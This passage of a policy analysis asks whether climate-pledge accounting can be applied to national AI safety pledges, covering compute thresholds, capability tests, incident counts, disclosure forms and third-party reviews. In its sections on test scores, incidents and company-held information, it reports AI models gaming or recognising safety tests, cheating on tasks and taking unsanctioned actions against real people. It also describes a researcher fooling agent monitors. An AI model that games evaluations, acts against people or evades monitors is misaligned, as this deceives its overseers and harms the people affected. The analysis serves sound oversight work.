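Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI model. Analysts can estimate it in much the same way as emissions, by multiplying an activity by a factor. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a value that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the same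 figure.

Analysts can instead calculate the compute from the hardware. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them need about a month to perform 10^25 operations. When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. But as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the Act regulates these models based on their capabilities, so compute is only a proxy for capability.

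Models trained with equal FLOP can differ in how dangerous they are, partly because they do different things. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes both video generators and language models that write software, which create quite different risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that compute does not measure how developers distribute a model or how people use it. A model that anyone can download and modify can have the same FLOP count as one that its developer keeps behind safeguards.

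The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling as developers find better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year. At those rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between 5 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 three years later, well below the EU's threshold. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

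One could try to correct for this with a conversion factor, as climate analysts do for methane, and count a FLOP in 2026 as several from 2023. But if gains are two- to sixfold a year, the factor after three years would be somewhere between 8 and 216. That is a 27-fold range, while methane's factors for 20 and 100 years differ only threefold. Other estimates do not narrow the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's models and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, but the plausible range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

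Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could explain most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and both help large training runs more than small ones. A correct factor would then depend on the run's size as well as its date.

Developers can also raise a model's capabilities after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. This uses more computation at inference, which is when someone runs the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more work at inference. None of the threshold rules it reviews, including the EU's, attaches any duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says developers can also get around a threshold by training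 a small model to imitate a large one, or by adapting an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses 10^14 FLOP per task would score 26 + 14 = 40, and so would a model with 10^24 and 10^16. This probably tracks capability better than training compute does. But users decide how much inference to pay for, so a model's score can change after a government has reported it. Logarithms also can't be meaningfully added across countries, so the measure loses the property that made compute attractive. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but their logarithms total 250, compared with 26 for the single run.

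### Counts of models and lengths of tasks

Counting the models above a compute threshold requires precise compute figures only for models near the threshold. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. It sensibly treats all versions of Llama 3.1-405B as one model, but a government with a pledge to meet could classify models as new or updated in whatever way suited it.

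The count also doesn't reflect size. Inflection-2, at 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, each count as one model. A pledge to allow no more than five models above the line would permit five very large ones but forbid six that barely cross it. The number of models above any fixed threshold is also rising fast. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

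The length of task a model can complete is closer to what people worry about. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 80%. Hours are easy to understand, and task length for software correlated strongly with Ho and colleagues' broader capability score (R² = 0.85).

The length of task a model can manage still depends on the chosen success rate and the kind of task. A model that can do a week of bookkeeping is less alarming than one that can do a day of hacking. Task lengths also cannot be added across countries, since two countries whose models can each manage four-hour tasks do not together have a model that can manage eight-hour tasks.

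Trends in task length are also hard to forecast, so a pledge relative to "business as usual" would have a very unstable baseline. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported that two newer models had substantially exceeded that trend too. Over three years, the first rate would multiply task length by 23 and the second by about 200.

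### Test scores, and models that recognise a test

Test scores are even more closely related to the harm. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, for example, and alignment tests measure whether it behaves as its developers intend. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.

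Each test has its own scale, but researchers can link the scales if enough models have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 tests of general ability, placing each model's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

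Like degrees Celsius, the scale has an arbitrary zero, set at the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande. The difference between two models' scores is meaningful, but adding the scores would be like adding the temperatures of two cities. The researchers also stress that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. The scale covers general ability, so a similar scale for danger would first require agreement on which dangers to test and how much weight to give each.

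A more basic difficulty is that many models can now tell when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

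Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but in only 4% of tasks it suspects are tests. During evaluations, it suspects a test 96% of the time, so evaluators will see it misbehave in about 4.6% of cases. Model B never suspects a test and misbehaves in 10% of cases, both in evaluations and in real use. Evaluators would conclude that A is about twice as safe as B, but in real use it is half as safe.

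The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like model A, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the auditors linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's published account about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

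If every model behaved better under test by the same margin, evaluators could subtract it. The evidence so far points in several directions:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after a line in its instructions identified the task as a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.
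- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model about the test changed little. Telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.
- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Believing in a test can therefore also go with worse behaviour, although the model often attacked even where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

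So nobody can apply a standard correction, and even specialists with unusual access can disagree about what an improved score means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being tested.

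Comparisons between countries would be least reliable if their models differed in test awareness, and these differences can change quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. If the measured rate of bad behaviour in Chinese models fell over that period, the cause could have been real progress or better recognition of tests.

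Capability scores have a related problem, because models sometimes cheat on the tests. AISI monitors for cheating but treats the number of attempts it detects as a minimum.

Regulators caught Volkswagen because researchers had tested its cars on the road. Evaluators can try to make AI tests similarly realistic, and they have built some that earlier models could not tell apart from ordinary use. They can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. But companies hold those records, so a government would need access before it could report a corrected score.

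### Staff, incidents and probabilities

Governments can easily count the money and people they devote to AI safety, and these figures can be added across countries once currencies are converted. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people. The unit gained powers to demand access to those models in August 2026, and 36 people with that access may achieve more than 100 without it. Staff numbers are therefore useful for checking a promise to hire people, but not for estimating how safe AI systems are.

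Incidents are actual harm or near misses, so a count of them seems more relevant. But governments may disagree about what counts as one incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. One government might record this as nine incidents and another as one. A country that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, and if other countries treat a high count as failure, its officials have a reason to monitor them less. Even an accurate count would mostly cover frequent, small failures, which may not help much in predicting rare catastrophes.

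The probability of catastrophe would be the ideal unit if anyone could measure it. It tracks the harm by definition, and a catastrophe that spreads worldwide is equally bad wherever it starts. Small probabilities can also be added with little error. If AI developed in one country has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade and AI developed in another has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.98%, provided the two risks are independent. In practice they would not be, since developers in both countries use similar methods and could make the same mistake.

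But no method exists for estimating these numbers that people with different views would accept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where a long record of flights and crashes lets engineers calculate risks precisely. Even careful assessments of advanced AI ultimately depend on judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluation group, checked the company's assessment of its own models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A government that had to estimate the risk from every developer in its territory as a percentage would have a strong incentive to choose a low one, and nobody could prove it wrong.

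### The case for counting compute anyway

Training compute is the only candidate that is both fairly close to the source of the danger and possible to count and sum. The California report lists three advantages: fairly authoritative methods for measuring it exist, outsiders may be able to verify it through the companies that run data centres, and developers can estimate it before they train a model. Test results, by contrast, are available only once the model exists.

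Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months, and that many would be hard to hide. Hiding them may get easier, because smuggling could spread chips more widely and developers are learning to split a training run between distant sites.

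Researchers disagree about whether these advantages are enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support compute thresholds, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would use them only alongside other measures. But that dispute is mostly about using compute to decide which models are dangerous, and including it as one line in a national inventory is a more modest proposal.

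For an inventory, governments would still have to agree whether to include failed runs and small experiments, and which country reports a run when a company based in one country trains its model in another. Otherwise both countries might count the run, or neither might. The climate rules on traded emission cuts show that governments can solve ordinary accounting problems like these.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models gives an idea of what a total would look like. Its estimates cover 25 of the models and add up to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok-3 accounts for 37% of this, which is not a plausible estimate of its share of the danger. The total omits the eight models without estimates, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose abilities depend heavily on inference.

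A yearly total for each country would show how much computation its developers used for training, how fast that amount was growing and whether the country had kept a promise to limit it. It would not show the size of the largest run, so governments would have to report that separately. Risk could also rise while the total stayed constant. If methods became two to six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same number of FLOP would achieve what had previously required 4 to 36 times as many.

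Such a total would be more like a country's energy use than its emissions. Energy statistics are useful by themselves, and statisticians can convert them into tonnes of CO2 because they know how much each fuel emits. To convert compute into danger in the same way, they would need to know how much danger each kind of model poses per FLOP, and models may distort the test results that could supply that figure.

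## Disclosure and tracking rules that could work for AI safety pledges

Much of what the Katowice rules require doesn't depend on measuring emissions. A country that pledges a building code has to describe its starting point, set a date, explain what the pledge leaves out and choose a way to show progress. A government could do the same for a pledge to test AI models or hire inspectors. No treaty requires this, but if a group of states agreed to borrow the climate rules, several of the rules would need little change. Others would need much faster revision, or legal powers over companies that climate ministries mostly don't need.

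### Two pledges on one form

Suppose that in early 2027 one government promises that its AI safety institute will test every model above a compute threshold before release, and another promises to pass an AI safety law and double its institute's staff by the end of 2028. The form below combines entries from the Katowice information list with entries from the summary that countries use to report progress.

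| Entry | Testing pledge | Law-and-staff pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | In 2026, companies released 10 models above 10^26 FLOP, and the institute tested 8 of them first | No law; 40 staff at the end of 2026 |
| Target | Test all such models | Law in force; 80 staff |
| Period | Each year, 2027 and 2028 | By 31 December 2028 |
| Definitions | "Test": the institute has three weeks' access and checks whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. "Release": first use by anyone outside the company | "In force": courts can fine companies that break the law. "Staff": full-time employees who evaluate models |
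| Data sources | Developers' declarations of compute; the institute's records | The official gazette; the institute's payroll |
| Left out, and why | Military models (secret); models that companies use only internally (the institute has no right of access) | Contractors (their number changes every month) |
| When the terms may change | The government may revise the threshold each January, and will then give results for the old and new figures | Never |
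| Effect on risk | No agreed method | No agreed method |

With these entries, anyone can check in early 2029 whether the law is in force, whether 80 people are on the payroll and whether the institute tested every model on the list. Without the definitions, the first government could count a model as tested because its developer had sent a summary of its own results. The second could reach 80 by transferring 40 officials from the ministry that promotes AI exports.

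The form also makes it easier to notice that the testing pledge commits the government to test models, but not to block one that fails. An AI version of the list should therefore include a question about what happens after a failed test, since even the answer "nothing" would be informative.

Even a carefully completed form leaves some questions open. Three weeks may be too short to find a dangerous ability, the new staff may not know how to look for one, and companies may comply with the law without becoming any safer. A government that pledges to close a coal plant can fill in the last row with a method and a tonnage. For the AI pledges, both governments have to state that they have no agreed method, which at least warns readers not to treat a staff count as a measure of safety.

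### Keeping the terms steady while the models change

The consistency rule would oblige each government to report using the definitions in its pledge. That is easy for a payroll but hard for tests, which can become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. If the institute kept its 2026 tests until 2028 for consistency, it might learn almost nothing from them.

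When methods change, climate statisticians can recalculate past years because the old coal figures are still on file. An institute that tests AI models can retest an old one only if the developer has kept it and still grants access. It would be more practical to require the old and new tests to be run side by side for one reporting round, with both results published. The comparison would fail if models recognised one set of tests more easily than the other.

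The rule on changing reference values needs a bigger adjustment. Under the Katowice guidance, a technical change to a reference value should reflect a revised inventory or better accuracy. A compute threshold needs updating even when every figure is accurate, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. States would have to allow these updates on a schedule announced in the pledge and require results under both the old and new thresholds. UNFCCC guidance already calls for countries to report changes in method openly.

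Companies have some practice at disclosing changes between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company changed since its previous report. It lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to the dates covered and the scope of redactions. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for the worse after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. Governments should make corrections like this too, although eleven months is a long time for a gap to go unnoticed.

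Disclosing changes to a pledge doesn't stop anyone from weakening it. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A state could likewise replace a strong AI safety pledge with a weak one and document every step. The Paris rules do not prevent this for climate pledges either.

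Explaining what a pledge leaves out is harder for AI than for climate. A reader can spot a missing sector in a climate pledge because the IPCC publishes a standard list of emission sources, but governments have no agreed list of AI dangers. The testing pledge openly leaves out models that companies use only internally, but readers might not notice if it also left out small models trained to imitate large ones.

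*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, suggests reporting against an existing catalogue of controls and naming the risk that each control addresses. For instance, the US standards agency NIST has a framework with 72 subcategories of practices. A government could use such a catalogue and explain each item it omits. This would expose many gaps, but it would miss any danger that the catalogue doesn't cover and the government hasn't thought of.

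### A rising count and a falling share

Self-chosen indicators would carry over to AI unchanged, and governments could still pick flattering ones. Suppose the first government reports how many models its institute tests, and the number rises from 8 in 2026 to 14 in 2028. If companies release twice as many large models in 2028 as in 2026, the indicator improves even though the institute tests a smaller share of them.

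| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 20 |
| Tested before release | 8 | 14 |
| Share tested | 80% | 70% |
| Released untested | 2 | 6 |
| Models above 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 12 |
| Tested before release | 4 | 11 |
| Share tested | 100% | 92% |

Because the government pledged to test every model, it should report the share of models tested, which fell from 80% to 70% as the number of untested models tripled. It could also truthfully announce a 75% increase in testing, which is a real achievement for the institute. The number of models tested would be the right indicator if the pledge had been to expand the institute's capacity.

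The last three rows show what could happen if the government raised the threshold in 2028. With the higher threshold applied to both years, testing falls from 100% to 92%. If the government instead compared the new 92% with the original 80%, testing would seem to have improved. Readers could see the fall only if the government published the number tested, the number released and the results under both thresholds.

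Even the share gives every model the same weight. The institute may have set sensible priorities if the six untested models were video generators, but a 95% share would not be very reassuring if one of them was the best hacking model in the country. A list of the untested models, with the reason each was left out, would be more useful than any of these percentages.

### What the Hiroshima reports contain

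Companies already report under a voluntary scheme that resembles an information list. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. G7 governments then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says its questions are built around the code's 11 actions.

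*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, eight from six other countries and none from China. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants.

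The framework has 39 questions about subjects including identifying risks, securing systems, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content. It sets no page limit or format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. A reader comparing two companies may therefore find a general policy in one report and details of a specific model in the other.

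Bogen and colleagues trace part of the vagueness to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not what it did. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans or pilots, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some of the large developers, which had the most to report, mostly pointed to documents they had already published. *Unmitigated?* points out that a company could submit a report without naming any risk it faced. Version 2.0 of the framework, released in May 2026, improves on this.

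The OECD's own view was more favourable. In a press release on its analysis of 20 submissions, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, it said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis relies on what organisations wrote about themselves, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of how well they follow it.

A form for states should therefore ask for numbers wherever they exist. Asked whether it tests advanced models before release, the government in the example would truthfully answer "yes", but asked how many models companies released and how many it tested first, it would report that it tested 14 of the 20.

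But harder questions may put volunteers off. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that helped develop the framework, and fewer than half of them submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues also describe interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Governments resisted comparison in Antalya for much the same reasons. A short set of compulsory questions, with the rest optional, would probably lose fewer participants than a long, demanding set.

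Official bodies can also be vague about their use of AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found that government statements about AI use varied substantially in what they disclosed. They were fairly good at showing who was responsible for AI, but the study concludes that they cannot replace checks on the systems themselves.

### Letting reviewers judge the evidence

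Reviewers under the Paris Agreement may not judge whether a pledge or an indicator is adequate. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic and colleagues did judge adequacy. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but they thought this was due mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

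The reviewers could therefore accept a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. They were comparing Anthropic's claim with Anthropic's evidence, so they didn't need a common unit or a theory of what each company owes the world. Experts reviewing the testing pledge could likewise find that three weeks of testing doesn't support a claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon, without saying whether the government should have promised more. They would have more freedom than Paris reviewers have and would still avoid the dispute over fair shares.

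METR has also given mixed verdicts on other parts of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published an updated review covering the changes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

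Critics doubt that such reviews are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about authority is correct, since Anthropic could have blocked the October review. But METR published a harsh judgment and Anthropic let it stand, so METR's dependence on Anthropic did not make this review flattering. Nobody can know how a less confident company would have reacted, or what reviewers would have found at companies that never invited them.

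If states made the pledges, reviewers nominated by other governments might have their own reasons to be harsh or lenient, and a government could refuse to admit experts from a rival. A permanent team with a guaranteed right of access would be more reliable, but governments that rejected milder scrutiny of their climate pledges are unlikely to accept one soon.

### Secrecy

Most of the form could be published with little risk of helping attackers, competitors or hostile states, although governments and companies will object to giving full answers on those grounds. For example, publishing that the institute tested 14 of 20 models, for three weeks each, doesn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model.

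Test results are more sensitive. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies at least disclose whether a model crosses a capability threshold, which they can do without giving its exact score. If publishing the details would be dangerous, companies would give the full results to a government safety institute, which would publish a summary.

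Reporting only whether a figure is above or below a threshold can hide a near miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2, which would have been much less worrying.

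Confidential review has its own drawback, because the public has to trust the reviewer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely shared their main conclusions, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Redactions can also change what readers conclude. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples missing from the public version of its report.

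METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. States could adopt this rule without revealing secrets. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants reviewers to go further and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and identify evaluators who are too friendly. Cotra also argues that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify, so the first task is to produce better evidence.

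Secrecy is therefore a poor excuse for leaving the form blank, but it is still a serious obstacle to showing outsiders, especially those who work for a rival government, why a reviewer reached a verdict.

### Information that only companies hold

Governments compile much of their emission inventories from fuel statistics they already collect. The government with the testing pledge, however, has to ask developers how much compute they used and which models they are about to release. If a company leaves out a model, the government may honestly but mistakenly report that it tested every one.

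Companies sometimes hold back important information. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Any government that published an incident count in the meantime would have left this incident out.

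Voluntary agreements don't solve the problem of checking whether safety controls work. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "police yourselves". If the United States made the accord its national pledge, it could easily report that six companies had signed, but it would rely on the companies to tell it whether the controls worked.

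Direct access can reveal things that a disclosure form would not. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard to do, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. If the company had only answered "yes, we monitor our agents" on a form, readers would not have learned about the weakness or why it was tolerable.

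The best reply to the objection is a law that gives the institute a right to data and access, which the EU's evaluators have had since August 2026. Without such powers, the first government in the invented example can test only what companies choose to show it, even though its pledge to test every large model sounds more ambitious than the second government's pledge to pass a law and hire 40 people.

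The reply doesn't help most states, because they have no leading developer in their territory. The EU can make access a condition of selling to its large market, but a small country that tried this might lose the product. Small states could still pledge things they control, such as staff, laws and rules for the AI their ministries buy. For anything else, they should state in the data-source entry that the figures come from companies and that nobody has checked them.

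### A five-year cycle

If a government fixed a compute threshold in 2026 and kept it until 2031, the threshold would lose most of its meaning as training methods improved. A five-year cycle is too slow for a pledge like this, though it might suit a promise to build up an institute.

The disclosure rules do not depend on a five-year cycle, however. States could make two-year pledges and update a few figures every six months. Anthropic's August 2026 report, its second that year, covered the six months from February to July. Frequent reporting would burden small administrations, but only a few countries have leading developers, so the others could report less often.

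A shared end year mainly makes emission pledges easier to add up. For AI pledges, common reporting periods would ensure that governments were describing the same generation of models, since a report on models from March may have little bearing on those from November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The Hiroshima framework instead accepts reports at any time, so one analysis can include answers written many months apart.

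Fixed dates also let companies avoid scrutiny by releasing a model just after the reporting period closes. Even quick reports are out of date by the time reviewers finish. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews appeared 14 and 16 weeks after that date. States would therefore need to add a duty to notify each other within days when a company releases an untested model or a major test stops working. The Paris rules have nothing similar, because a national emissions total rarely changes enough in a week to matter.

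The speed objection is strongest against the procedure for changing the rules. The Parties adopted the Katowice list in 2018 and won't finish their first review of it until 2028 at the earliest. An AI form with ten-year-old definitions of "model", "test" and "release" would be nearly useless. States could let a technical panel update the definitions every year by majority vote, but some governments would have to report under terms they had opposed. Countries with leading AI developers have the most to lose from this, and the system would be of little use without them.

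## Totals and effort comparisons that AI safety pledges could not support

A disclosure form lets readers check an AI safety pledge against its own terms. Climate analysts also use tonnes to convert one pledge into the terms of another, add pledges up, measure the shortfall against a goal, count traded cuts and compare costs, but AI has no equivalent unit.

### Converting, adding and trading without a tonne

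The government with the testing pledge left six models untested in 2028. Suppose it hires enough staff to test them, and an analyst wants to know how much safer this makes anyone. The calculation has the same shape as the one that turns solar farms into tonnes:

dangerous releases prevented = extra tests × share of models that are dangerous × chance that a test reveals the danger × chance that the developer then fixes it

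If 1% of models are dangerous, tests reveal 30% of the dangers and developers fix half of those, the six tests prevent 0.009 dangerous releases on average. If the figures are 20%, 90% and 90%, they prevent about one. The two results differ by a factor of more than 100, and although these values are invented, nobody has the records to rule out either set. For the solar farms, the estimate changed by a factor of 2.5 depending on whether they displaced coal or gas, and grid operators can find out which plants reduced their output.

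The chance that a test reveals a danger is especially hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Pledges of 14 tested models, 80 staff and one new law can't be added together without a way to convert them to a common unit. Even identical pledges are awkward to combine. If three countries' institutes each test the same 20 models, they run 60 tests, but the later tests may either catch what the first ones missed or repeat the same questions.

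It is also unclear which country should count an AI risk in its total. Each country reports the CO2 emitted within its borders. But a company in one country might release a model, someone in a second might remove its safeguards, and the resulting attack might hit hospitals in a third. Each government could argue that another should count the risk.

UNEP can calculate an emissions gap because the pledges and the benchmark are both in tonnes. Governments have not agreed on a maximum acceptable risk from AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A government can still measure the gap to its own target, which here is six models, but closing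 it would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Trading fails for a more practical reason. Suppose the government pays for six tests abroad and counts them towards its pledge, as a country can do with purchased emission cuts. It would report 20 tests for 20 models, but six of its own models would still be untested. If one of those six could help someone build a weapon, the foreign tests would not reveal it. Paying for tests abroad may be an excellent use of money, as long as the government doesn't count them in place of its own.

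Comparing AI safety pledges by cost per unit would reward less thorough work as well as efficiency. If one institute spends $56 million on testing 14 models and another spends $20 million on testing 10, the second spends half as much per model. It may be more efficient, or it may test each model for three days instead of three weeks. Cost per tonne avoids this problem because avoiding a tonne of emissions does the same good whatever it costs.

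Total spending on safety as a share of GDP can be calculated without a unit of safety, so it could still serve as a rough measure of effort. As in climate policy, though, wasteful spending would count as greater effort. The measure would also omit what may be the largest cost, the business a developer can lose to less cautious competitors when it delays a release for more testing. The size of that loss depends on how fast those competitors move.

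### Pledges to cut risk below a forecast

A government could promise to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe 30% below business as usual. The pledge would permit a 7% chance of catastrophe by 2035 if the government's forecasters put the business-as-usual chance at 10%, but only 0.07% if they put it at 0.1%. The first limit is 70 times the risk that the lower forecast assumes with no pledge. By comparison, Türkiye's emission forecast for 2030 was more than 50% above an independent estimate.

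The two percentages are illustrative, but experts do disagree this widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could plausibly end in human extinction. The experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will use them. Any forecast has to assume answers to all three questions. Even for capabilities alone, the report presents four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress.

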